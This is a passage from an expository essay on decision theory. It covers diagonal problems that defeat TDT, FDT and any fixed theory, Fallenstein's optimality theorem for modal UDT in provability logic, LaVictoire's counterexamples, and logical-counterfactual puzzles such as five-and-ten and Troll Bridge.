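TDT could avoid this defeat by recommending both boxes. The simulated agent would then take both, box B would be empty, and nobody could get more than $1,000. TDT would tie with CDT, but its followers would get $999,000 less than before. Pointwise optimality only compares a theory with its rivals on the same problem, so it ranks tying at $1,000 above getting $1,000,000 when a rival gets more. A defender of TDT can reasonably call this a fault in the standard. But the argument doesn't depend on this problem, because other diagonal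 problems leave the theory no way to force a tie.

### Skalse's two boxes

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version that works against any theory X. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it in this problem, and holds $2,000 if X does not. The player knows this rule and may take only one box.

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which leaves three cases. If X permits only the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000, so followers of X get $1,000 and a rival who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X permits only the opaque box, that box is empty, so followers of X get nothing and a rival who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

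In the third case, X permits either box, perhaps with a choice of probabilities for each. The opaque box is empty because X permits taking it. A rival theory that insists on the transparent box always gets $1,000. A follower of X might also take the transparent box for certain, and then she does as well as the rival. But X also permits her to take the opaque box, or to risk taking it, so following X doesn't guarantee that she does as well. (Skalse later writes that the opaque box holds $2,000 in one version of this case, which contradicts his own rule for filling it.)

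| What X permits | Opaque box | Follower of X gets | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box only | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Opaque box only | empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

If X is FDT, the first case applies. An FDT agent who imagines taking the opaque box imagines FDT recommending it, and therefore imagines the box empty, so she takes the $1,000. A CDT agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take the $2,000. If X is CDT, CDT agents have the same trouble as in Death in Damascus, because expecting to take either box makes the other look better.

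When X gives a single recommendation, the problem is a short environment program:

```
D(A):
    recommended = X(D)
    if recommended is "opaque":  opaque_box = 0
    otherwise:                   opaque_box = 2,000
    choice = A()
    if choice is "opaque":       return opaque_box
    otherwise:                   return 1,000
```

Here X(D) is what X returns when given D's source code, which D can contain by quining. D includes a complete copy of X, but it uses the player A only by calling it, as the program for Newcomb's problem does.

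Skalse argues on similar grounds that the problem is fair. Someone could set it up without knowing which theory the player follows, and the payoff depends only on which box the player takes. The problem is also winnable, since a better option is available to every player. It is less open to objection than Newcomb's problem in two respects. First, setting it up requires only computing what X recommends, which must be possible if anyone can use X, rather than predicting the player. Second, Joyce's defence of two-boxers, that one-boxers had better options, does not apply, because every player faces the same boxes with the same contents.

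Patching the theory fixes only the problem the patch was written for. Suppose X permits either box, and we add a clause telling its followers to take the transparent box in this problem. This gives a new theory, X+, and the same recipe produces a problem that defeats X+. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior probabilities, the recipe can include those too.

A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved, and adding that sentence as an axiom still leaves another unproved. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) compares a related theorem to the no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory. The related theorem shows that no decision algorithm always satisfies a condition called counterfactual optimization, and the no-free-lunch theorems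 suggest that no single property picks out the good learning algorithms. If the comparison holds, the most one can hope for in decision theory may be a proof that only a certain family of algorithms has some desirable property.

### The argument in provability logic

Provability logic turns the argument into a theorem about every modal decision theory with at least two actions and two outcomes. Let a stand for the player's action and b for the action that theory T would take. We define the conditions for the outcomes, best first, as

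- F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b)
- F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b)

and any further outcomes never occur. The player gets the best outcome by acting differently from T and the second best by acting the same.

For this to be a diagonal problem, b must be what T does in this very problem. When T itself is the player, the two actions are the same, so the outcome is F(b, b). We therefore need a sequence of formulas B for which GL proves

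B ↔ T(F(B, B))

The universe appears in T only inside provability boxes, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a B exists. The diagonal problem is then P(a) = F(a, B). Because P(B) is F(B, B), GL also proves B ↔ T(P(B)), which is the condition for B to be T's action on P. So T gets the second-best outcome, and any agent that acts differently gets the best one.

P is provably extensional because the player's action a occurs only outside the provability boxes. B may contain boxes, but it is now a fixed formula that doesn't mention the player.

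The crude theory described earlier, which takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome occurs and action 2 otherwise, is a simple example. In its own diagonal problem, the theory would get the best outcome only if its action differed from itself, which is a contradiction. So "PA proves that the best outcome occurs" reduces to □⊥, and the theory takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent. Assuming PA is consistent, it takes action 2 and gets the second-best outcome.

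An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. The condition for that outcome is ¬(a₁ ↔ □⊥), which is equivalent to a₁ ↔ ¬□⊥. This is the earlier example of a fair problem whose payoffs PA cannot establish, so that example is a diagonal problem for this theory. Adding the true axiom that PA is consistent would let the theory find the better action, but the strengthened theory would have its own diagonal problem.

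### Randomising

In the formal version, T's action is a fixed fact that the environment can refer to. But an agent can avoid defeat in the simplest diagonal problems if it can toss a coin whose outcome the environment can't predict. Suppose a predictor simulates T choosing between two boxes and puts $100 in the box that the simulated agent doesn't choose. If T chooses by tossing a coin, the simulated toss and the real one are independent, so T gets the $100 half the time. No rival can do better, because each box is equally likely to hold the money.

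drnickbone's second problem closes this way out. There are ten boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the player may take only one. The predictor has worked out the probability with which a TDT agent would take each box, and she has put the money in the box with the lowest probability. If several boxes tie for lowest, she uses the one with the smallest number. She doesn't have to foresee how any coin will land.

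A commenter pointed out that the construction works against any theory. With N boxes, T's chance of winning is the smallest of the probabilities with which it takes each box. These probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/N. With ten boxes, T does best by taking each with probability 1/10. The money is then in box 1, and T wins $100,000 on average. A rival who works this out takes box 1 and wins the million every time. With a thousand boxes, T would win at most $1,000 on average.

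This depends on the predictor noticing an exact tie, since the slightest change in T's probabilities can move the money to another box. Another commenter suggested letting her only simulate T and observe what it does. If she runs one simulation and puts the money at random in one of the nine boxes the simulated agent didn't take, T can again choose uniformly and do as well as anyone. But she could run a billion simulations and treat the probabilities as equal unless the frequencies differ significantly. T's chance of winning might then be only very slightly above 10%. Or she could read T's code and see where it uses random bits.

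But diagonal problems don't need such a sudden jump. In drnickbone's first problem, the predictor could fill box B with a probability equal to TDT's probability of taking one box. TDT's average winnings then change smoothly with that probability and are highest when it is 1. So TDT still takes one box for certain and earns $1,000 less than CDT.

### Comparing each theory on its own version

A footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares describes a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent, Fiona. As a remedy, they suggest comparing Fiona with a CDT agent, Carl, by her result in "act differently from Fiona" and his result in "act differently from Carl".

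This proposal replaces a single problem with a template with a blank for a theory's name, and each theory plays the version with its own name filled in. In the game about acting differently, every theory then does equally badly. In drnickbone's first problem, the change brings back Newcomb's problem, and FDT comes out far ahead. An FDT agent playing against a simulated FDT agent gets $1,000,000, while a CDT agent playing against a simulated CDT agent finds box B empty and gets $1,000.

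The footnote leaves open how to find the analogous problem in a principled and general way, or whether one always exists. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a commenter describes a variant which suggests that finding it would not always be enough. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. Only the simulated TDT agent does, so box B is full half the time. A TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000, while a CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000. (The comment gives $500,500 for CDT, which appears to be a slip.) Swapping the names of the theories leaves the description unchanged, so this problem is its own analogue, and TDT still earns less.

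One reply in the discussion was that CDT makes a mistake here, but the mistake costs CDT's followers less than it costs TDT's. Whatever the other theory recommends, a theory adds $499,000 to its followers' average winnings by recommending one box. When CDT recommends both, its followers forgo that gain and TDT's followers lose $500,000. This is a good defence of TDT's advice, but it doesn't restore pointwise optimality, since a TDT agent still leaves with less than a CDT agent who walks into the same room with the same boxes.

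Another idea is to exclude diagonal problems. Every theory fails its own, so they can't show that one theory is worse than another, and one theory might still be best on the remaining problems. This would require a precise rule for which problems to exclude. A rule against simulating a named theory is hard to apply, because an environment might carry out an equivalent calculation without containing the theory's name. The commenter who drew the comparison with Gödel was pessimistic, and likened the project to proving that arithmetic is complete except for sentences like Gödel's.

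### Whether the players face the same problem

Commenters on drnickbone's post also objected that the TDT agent and her rivals are in different positions. A CDT agent knows that she isn't the simulated agent, because the simulated agent follows TDT. A TDT agent can't tell whether she is the simulated agent, because of the theory she follows rather than anything she chooses. The objection has less force against Skalse's version, where someone could work out X's recommendation without simulating a person who wonders whether she is real.

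Skalse considers a more general form of this response, which needs an account of when two agents face the same decision problem. He distinguishes three kinds of equivalence:

- Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and actions, the actions have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
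- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition.

When a follower of X and a follower of a rival theory Y face X's diagonal problem, their situations are physically and experientially equivalent. But if they know which theories they follow, their situations are not epistemically equivalent. The follower of X regards her choice as evidence about what X recommends, and therefore about what is in the opaque box, while the follower of Y has no reason to treat her choice that way. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, Y has not outperformed X on any problem, and the argument fails.

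Skalse points out that this would also disqualify some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories can predict their choices and infer whether box B is full. They are then in different epistemic states, so by this standard they face different problems, and the $1,000,000 that one wins doesn't count as evidence against the other's theory. The standard allows the comparison only if the agents can't predict their own choices.

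That is a serious problem for a defender of FDT, whose case against CDT rests largely on comparing payoffs in Newcomb's problem. The standard may exclude even more than Skalse says. Read literally, it requires both agents to assign the same probability to every proposition, including the proposition that the person about to choose follows CDT. Two agents who know that they follow different theories can't agree about that in any problem. A defender could instead require agreement only about the boxes and the rule for filling them, but a follower of X and a follower of Y who have both worked out X's recommendation already agree about those.

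Skalse also discusses the possibility that X gives the right advice even though Y's followers get more. X's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended only the opaque box, so the transparent box seems right for them. But the opaque box is clearly right for Y's followers, who get $2,000 from it. The rational choice would therefore depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse doubts that this is ultimately different from claiming that the two agents face different problems.

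### Telling a theory what its rival does

Another response is that the winner of a diagonal problem has only done more computing. In the problem with ten boxes, a CDT agent has to work out UDT's probabilities before she knows where the money is, so she has to think for longer than the UDT agent. We should expect that an agent with eleven years to think can beat one with ten. On this view, the CDT agent knows something the UDT agent doesn't, but she is no wiser.

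The defender of UDT who made this point proposed a weaker standard. Suppose a rival agent takes action r on problem P. An agent who follows our theory is told this, and must then do at least as well on P as the rival. UDT meets this standard in the problem with ten boxes. The predictor placed the money by studying a UDT agent who had not been told the rival's choice, so a UDT agent who learns that the CDT agent takes box 1 can also take box 1 and win the million.

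This explanation doesn't fit every diagonal problem. In drnickbone's first problem, a CDT agent doesn't have to work out what TDT recommends, because taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty. In the formal version, T takes only one of the available actions, so some rule of the form "always take action i" beats it without computing anything. Whoever picked that rule may have known more than T or may just have been lucky, but the winning agent itself does no extra thinking.

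Limiting the environment's computing power would exclude some of these problems. If an agent has a halting oracle and the predictor does not, the predictor can't in general simulate the agent or build the diagonal problem against it. But a more powerful predictor can do both. And if the agent's program sometimes runs forever, a predictor with a halting oracle can make the payoff depend on whether the program halts.

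The weaker standard also has its own diagonal problem, as the person who proposed it soon noticed. The predictor fills box B with the probability that a UDT agent, told that the CDT agent takes both boxes, will take only one. A UDT agent given this hint expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one and the box is full. The CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000, and the UDT agent does not match that, even with the hint.

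A rule that always copied its rival would pass the test on every extensional problem, because agents who act alike get the same outcome. But in Newcomb's problem, an agent using that rule with CDT as the rival would take both boxes. A predictor who had studied the agent would therefore leave box B empty, and the agent would get $1,000, the same as a CDT agent.

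## What has been proved optimal, and where the proof stops

Every modal decision theory loses on its own diagonal problem, so none is pointwise optimal on extensional problems. But a weaker positive result holds for modal UDT, a version of UDT that chooses by searching for proofs of what its actions lead to. Benja Fallenstein proved in November 2014 that for each provably extensional problem, some true axiom lets modal UDT do as well as any agent could. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already proved a version for agents that only look for proofs up to a certain length.

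### The algorithm

Modal UDT goes back to Slepnev, who set it out as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. (The post now carries a 2017 date, but Fallenstein was already building on it in 2014.) His simplest example has a sentence A, which we can read as "the agent acts", and a sentence O, for "the good outcome occurs". A is true exactly when PA proves that A implies O:

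A ↔ □(A → O)

If O is A itself, A → O is trivial, so A is true and the good outcome occurs. If O is ¬A, A is equivalent to □⊥, which is false if PA is consistent, so the good outcome still occurs. In both cases A has the truth value that makes O true, although neither sentence causes the other.

With more actions and outcomes, the algorithm is

```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in order:
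        if PA proves "if the agent takes action i, outcome j occurs":
            take action i
take action 1
```

The last line is a default for when every search fails. Slepnev's own version is equivalent: it first collects all the provable implications, then takes the action paired with the best outcome.

The agent has to know whether a proof of any length exists, so as a program it needs a halting oracle. Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn such a program into a formula by reading off the conditions under which it returns each action. For two actions and two outcomes, the formula is

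A₁ ↔ □(A₁ → U₁) ∨ (¬□(A₂ → U₁) ∧ (□(A₁ → U₂) ∨ ¬□(A₂ → U₂)))

The agent takes action 1 if the first search succeeds, or if the first two fail and either the third succeeds or the fourth fails. The universe occurs only inside boxes, so this is a modal decision theory, which means that pairing it with any problem gives exactly one result. According to *A primer on provability logic*, also by Fallenstein, that uniqueness extends to solutions written in the full language of arithmetic. The statement "the program returns action 1" is one of these solutions, so the formula correctly describes what the program with the oracle does.

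In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent gets the million (U₁) if and only if it takes one box (A₁). Modal UDT first searches for a proof that taking one box implies getting the million. That proof is trivial, so modal UDT takes one box.

A commenter on cousin_it's post pointed out that nobody has to tell this agent where it is in the universe. If another program is provably equivalent to the agent, that program automatically counts as a copy in the proofs. FDT needs someone to supply a graph with this information, while modal UDT gets it from the proofs but needs an oracle.

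### The theorem and its proof

Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem P, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get on P. The axiom φ is written as a formula of GL with no propositional variables. PA+φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so "PA+φ proves ψ" can be written as □(φ → ψ), and the whole argument can be carried out in GL.

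Fallenstein's φ describes f, the problem's fixed function from actions to outcomes. For each action i, φ includes the statement that an agent who always takes action i gets outcome f(i). These statements are true by the definition of f. Let j\* be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i\* be the first action that leads to it.

Half of the proof shows that the agent can find a proof in PA+φ that action i\* leads to outcome j\*. If the agent takes i\*, it acts like the simple agent that always takes i\*. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA can prove that the two then get the same outcome, and φ includes the statement that the simple agent gets j\*. The search therefore stops at this pair, if not earlier.

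The other half shows that it doesn't stop earlier. Suppose it did, at some action i′ and outcome j′. Then the agent takes i′, and PA+φ proves that taking i′ leads to j′. Since φ and the axioms of PA are true, whatever they prove is true, so j′ occurs. But j′ can't be better than j\*, because j\* is the best available outcome. It can't be the same as j\* either, because then i′ would be an earlier action leading to j\*, and i\* was the first. So the agent takes i\* and gets j\*.

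This second half also answers a worry about using implications to choose. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so if PA+φ proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that taking the action leads to the best outcome imaginable. But the agent would take the action as soon as it found the second proof, so PA+φ would have proved something false, namely that the agent won't take it.

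### A worked example

In the earlier problem where the good outcome occurs exactly when a₁ ↔ ¬□⊥ is true, action 1 leads to the good outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 leads to it if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the right choice is action 1.

Plain modal UDT finds a proof about action 2 here, so it doesn't fall back on its default, which would have been correct. PA can prove that if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the first statement that the agent looks for, and the agent would take action 1. So PA also proves that if the agent takes action 2, then PA is consistent, in which case action 2 leads to the bad outcome.

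The agent looks for four statements in order:

| Statement | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|
| Action 1 leads to the good outcome | No. PA also proves "if PA is inconsistent, the agent takes action 1", and together these would prove PA's consistency. |
| Action 2 leads to the good outcome | No. The agent would take action 2 and get the bad outcome, so PA would have proved a falsehood. |
| Action 1 leads to the bad outcome | No. The agent would take action 1 and get the good outcome, so again PA would have proved a falsehood. |
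| Action 2 leads to the bad outcome | Yes. |

So the agent takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome. This is the diagonal problem for the crude theory that looks only for a proof of the best outcome, and modal UDT fails on it too.

Now let φ be ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA+φ immediately proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome, so the first search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets the good outcome. Fallenstein's recipe produces the same axiom, because "action 1 leads to the good outcome" and "action 2 leads to the bad outcome" are both equivalent to the consistency of PA.

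### How much the axiom has to contain

An agent given a complete and accurate list of payoffs should pick the best one, so if φ had to be such a list, the theorem would show little more than that modal UDT isn't confused by proofs about its own behaviour. Two later improvements weaken the requirement on φ.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested one optimality result in a comment, and Fallenstein proved it in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. The result covers any rival modal decision theory T and any provably extensional problem. If φ is true and PA+φ proves which action T takes on the problem and which outcome it gets, then modal UDT with φ does at least as well as T. When T takes action i and gets outcome j, extensionality lets PA+φ prove that modal UDT would also get j by taking i. The search therefore stops at that pair or at one with an outcome at least as good. Because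 the axioms are true, modal UDT gets the outcome in the proof. φ need not settle the outcomes of the other actions.

This resembles the standard of telling a theory what its rival does, except that φ must also determine the rival's payoff. This requirement rules out the counterexample to that standard, in which a UDT agent takes one box despite knowing that the CDT agent takes both. In that example, she has no axiom that lets her prove the CDT agent earns $1,001,000. If she had one, she would take both boxes too. A predictor modelling her would then withhold the $1,000,000, and the axiom would be false.

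The other improvement, by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, removes the need for axioms about particular problems and rivals. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In GL, PA+n amounts to PA plus the single axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ is n boxes in a row. For every provably extensional problem, modal UDT gets the best available outcome if it searches in PA+n for a large enough n.

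This works because a statement such as "an agent who always takes action 1 gets the good outcome" is a closed formula of GL, one with no propositional letters. Every closed formula is equivalent to a logical combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ makes the first n of these false, so for large enough n, PA+n proves or disproves the combination. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* first described this fact as an unpublished folk theorem, but a later note credits the logician George Boolos with a published proof.

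This version is much more informative than the original theorem because the consistency axioms don't mention actions, payoffs or rivals. Someone who trusts PA has good reason to accept them without knowing anything about the problem, though she doesn't know in advance how many she will need.

### Why the diagonal argument still holds

The theorem and the diagonal argument are compatible because their quantifiers come in a different order. Fallenstein proved that

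for every P there is a true φ such that modal UDT with φ is optimal on P.

Pointwise optimality would require that

there is a true φ such that, for every P, modal UDT with φ is optimal on P.

For any fixed φ, modal UDT is a particular modal decision theory, so it has its own diagonal problem, just as every whole number has a larger one.

In the worked example, if the payoff rule uses "PA+1 is consistent" instead of "PA is consistent", modal UDT using PA+1 fails by the same four steps as before, and modal UDT using PA+2 succeeds. Plain modal UDT also succeeds, because none of its four searches finds a proof and its default action is the right one. So adding true axioms can make the agent do worse on a given problem, until the axioms are strong enough to settle the payoffs.

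On every diagonal problem for modal UDT, some rival does better by always taking a certain action. Christiano's strengthening also implies that the agent's axioms, φ, don't settle what that rival gets, because if they did, modal UDT with φ would do at least as well.

A designer might try to avoid this by choosing n after looking at the problem. PA+n settles every closed formula whose boxes are nested at most n deep, so she could count the boxes and run modal UDT with that many consistency axioms. Her rule would get the best available outcome on every provably extensional problem in GL. But it isn't a modal decision theory, because it inspects the text of the problem. It succeeds because no formula of GL can make the payoff depend on the rule's choice in the way a diagonal problem requires. If we extended the rule to environments that can run it, one of them could be its diagonal problem.

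### When the environment predicts the agent

The theorem covers environments that run the agent, as the program for Newcomb's problem does, or at least respond to what the agent actually does. In the payoff formula, a predictor that runs the agent appears as A₁, and one that relies on proofs in PA appears as □A₁.

Provability is a convenient stand-in for a predictor's knowledge because it is exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that the meaning of provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic is not in philosophical dispute, unlike that of knowledge or necessity. The difference between A₁ and □A₁ is also exact, because an agent can take action 1 even if PA does not prove that it will.

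Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed that Fallenstein's result does not extend to predictors of this kind. Suppose an agent can take action a or action b, and consider two problems:

- In the a-problem, the good outcome occurs if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- In the b-problem, the good outcome occurs if and only if PA proves that the agent takes b.

An agent that always takes a wins the a-problem, and one that always takes b wins the b-problem. But no modal decision theory wins both problems.

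To see why, suppose some theory T did. Then PA proves that T takes a in the a-problem and b in the b-problem, since winning requires this. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every box in T's formula would be true regardless of its contents. T refers to its environment only inside boxes, so it would take the same action in both problems. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if PA is inconsistent, T takes the same action in both problems. But PA also proves that T takes different actions in them, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do that only if it is inconsistent.

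Unlike diagonal problems, these two don't refer to any theory, and anyone could write them down before knowing which theories will be tested on them. So the usual complaint that someone designed the environment to make a particular theory fail doesn't apply.

If modal UDT considers a before b, then in the a-problem it first looks for a proof that taking a leads to the good outcome. Here, that means a proof that if it takes a, PA proves that it takes a. If PA proved this, the agent would take a, and PA could verify that it does. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the proof exists, so modal UDT takes a and gets the good outcome.

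In the b-problem, modal UDT takes b and still gets the bad outcome. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first search would succeed and it would take a. A proof that it takes b would therefore prove that PA is consistent, and PA has no such proof. This argument can be carried out in PA, which proves that taking b leads to the bad outcome. The agent's first three searches fail, because success in any of them would mean that PA had proved a falsehood or its own consistency. The fourth search finds the proof that b leads to the bad outcome, and the agent takes b as a result.

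Adding an axiom φ to PA doesn't help. If PA were inconsistent, PA+φ would be too, so the first search would still succeed and the agent would still take a. PA therefore cannot prove that modal UDT takes b, whatever φ is. So modal UDT does worse on the b-problem than an agent that always takes b, even if φ is chosen for that problem. If modal UDT considered b first, it would fail on the a-problem instead.

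Fallenstein's proof breaks down at the step that relies on extensionality. That step requires modal UDT to get the same outcome as the simple agent that always takes the same action. In the b-problem, both agents take b, but they get different outcomes because PA can prove that the simple agent takes b and can't prove that modal UDT does.

### Stronger predictors

No modal theory can win both problems even if we give the predictor a stronger system, PA+M for some large M, to help it follow the agent's reasoning. A comment quoted in *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that an agent could then win both by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails, but LaVictoire's argument against the b-problem being winnable alongside its counterpart still applies. If PA+M were inconsistent, the predictor would prove everything, and both problems would give the good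 outcome whatever the agent did. A modal theory still couldn't tell them apart, so it would take the same action in both. A theory that won both would therefore let PA+M prove its own consistency.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* is about a modified agent called escalating modal UDT. Each of its searches uses a stronger system than the last, starting with PA, then PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Later searches can therefore take into account that earlier ones failed, which ordinary modal UDT often cannot do. LaVictoire had conjectured that a predictor using PA+M, with M larger than the number of searches, would always predict this agent correctly, and that the agent would do well in simple environments containing such a predictor. The post gives a counterexample to each part. In one environment, with payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, an agent that always takes the same action does better than escalating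 modal UDT. The post suggests that a predictor that always succeeds might need far more than extra consistency axioms, for example every true arithmetical statement up to some level of complexity.

Defenders of the claim about fair problems can correctly reply that these problems are not fair. Two agents take b and get different outcomes, so the b-problem fails every definition of fairness on which only behaviour counts, and Fallenstein's theorem still holds. But the predictor responds to the agent's choice as well as it can foresee it, rather than rewarding a style of reasoning for its own sake. Any real predictor has limits. If fairness excludes every predictor whose limits affect the payoff, a theorem about fair problems covers Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor but may not cover the people and programs that try to predict one another in practice. Two modal agents who play against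 each other face the same difficulty, since each can predict the other only by proving things about it.

### Other agents or other actions

The b-problem also raises a question about what Fallenstein's standard measures. In the theorem, an agent is optimal if no other agent in its place would have got a better outcome. Modal UDT fails this test in the b-problem even though the agent that beats it takes the same action, so it is hard to say what modal UDT should have done differently.

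In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein distinguishes asking whether another agent would have done better from asking whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. To Fallenstein, the second question seems to be the one we really care about, but the first is easier to analyse. During Easwaran's visit to MIRI, Fallenstein and colleagues chose the easier question and, to their surprise, soon had a proof.

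The two questions can have different answers on a diagonal problem. Another agent gets the best outcome by acting differently from T. But if T had acted differently, the environment's copy of T would presumably have done so too, and T would still have got the second-best outcome. By that standard T made no mistake. To apply the standard in general, however, we need to know what would have happened if a fixed program had returned something it does not return.

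## Counterfactuals about a program's own output

An agent running a deterministic program A() has to compare the consequences of different outputs, although A() has only one. If A() returns 5, asking what would happen if it returned 10 means assuming something logically impossible. A logical counterfactual states what would follow if a fixed program had an output it doesn't have.

The usual ways of interpreting "if" fail here. If A() returns 5, then "if A() returns 10, the agent gets nothing" and "if A() returns 10, the agent gets a million dollars" are both true as ordinary implications. EDT's conditional probabilities are undefined for an act the agent knows she won't perform. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the difficulty arises for any deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment, even without a predictor.

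### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, where only the money matters. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a version in which the agent A and the universe U each have access to the other's source code:

```
U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5

A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
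        "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                           return 10
```

We would expect the agent to prove that taking $5 yields 5 and taking $10 yields 10, and so to take the $10. But if the search is long enough, it always takes the $5. Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument goes as follows:

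1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. The search finds the proof, with x = 5 and y = 0. Since x is greater than y, A() returns 5.
3. U() then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A() does not return 10, so the second half of S has a false condition and is true as well.
5. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves this implication.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
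7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The statement PA proved, "If A() = 10 then U() = 0", is true because A() returns 5, and A() returns 5 because it found that proof. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent can't correct the mistake by searching for longer, because it makes the mistake only when its search is long enough to find the proof.

The example relies partly on the agent treating the two actions differently, since it takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and the $10 by default. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs about both actions and took the better action would take the $10 here, because the genuine proofs are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If we replace U() with a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the shortest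 proof may be spurious.

The five-and-ten problem is fair by any of the earlier definitions, since the payoff is the amount taken. A program that just returns 10 earns twice as much as this agent.

### Playing chicken

One repair, called the chicken rule, has the agent first check whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If PA does prove this, the agent immediately takes that action.

Suppose PA proved S under this rule. PA can also prove, from the text of U(), that if A() = 10 then U() = 10, so it would prove that A() does not return 10. The rule would then make the agent return 10 and receive 10, so S would be false. The implication needed for Löb's theorem, that S is true if it is provable, therefore no longer follows. Modal UDT doesn't need a separate rule, because its order of search has the same effect.

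If PA proves only true statements, the chicken rule never takes effect, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would cause it to take that action. The rule still has a drawback, which is that PA can't rule out any of the agent's actions in advance, however obvious the choice is. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would take whichever action the rule checks first, without considering its consequences. Within PA, then, the agent's taking a certain action can be evidence that PA is inconsistent.

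### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post by Abram Demski presenting results by Sam Eisenstat, uses that connection. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay put, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the purely logical version, the troll does this exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

The agent chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and it starts by looking for a proof that crossing pays 10. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose PA proves X and the agent crosses. Since staying provably pays 0, the agent must have found either a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that it pays 0. Either proof, combined with X, implies that the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't cross. PA then proves every statement about what happens if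 the agent crosses, including that it gets 10. PA can therefore verify that the agent's first search succeeds and that it crosses, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge.

So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and the agent stays put. An agent that always crosses gets 10.

This version is provably extensional because the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fixed fact about PA, so Fallenstein's theorem applies. With the extra axiom that PA is consistent, the agent's first search succeeds and it crosses. But a troll that tests the consistency of this stronger system would stop the agent again.

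Demski accepts that a proof-based agent might reasonably refuse to cross, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. He objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure what would happen. It reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. One commenter thought the agent could sanely reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that it is consistent, and so must be inconsistent, and so had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move should work out where it leads without first assuming that only a bad player would make it. Otherwise she may avoid the move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she avoids it.

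His probabilistic version makes the mistake harder to excuse. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. If it gives an action probability 0, it takes that action. Otherwise it maximises expected utility and stays put in a tie. If the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0, the troll blows up the bridge. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10. Then crossing has expected utility −10, so the agent would cross only because of the probability-0 rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to −10.

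A probabilistic agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it doesn't weigh a small risk against the gain of 10. It would refuse to cross even if being blown up were worth −0.000001. Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help, because the proof works again if the troll also punishes crossing on a tie. Demski also reports, without giving the proof, that an agent using a logical inductor might cross safely for many rounds, earning 10 each time, and then stop once it finds the argument.

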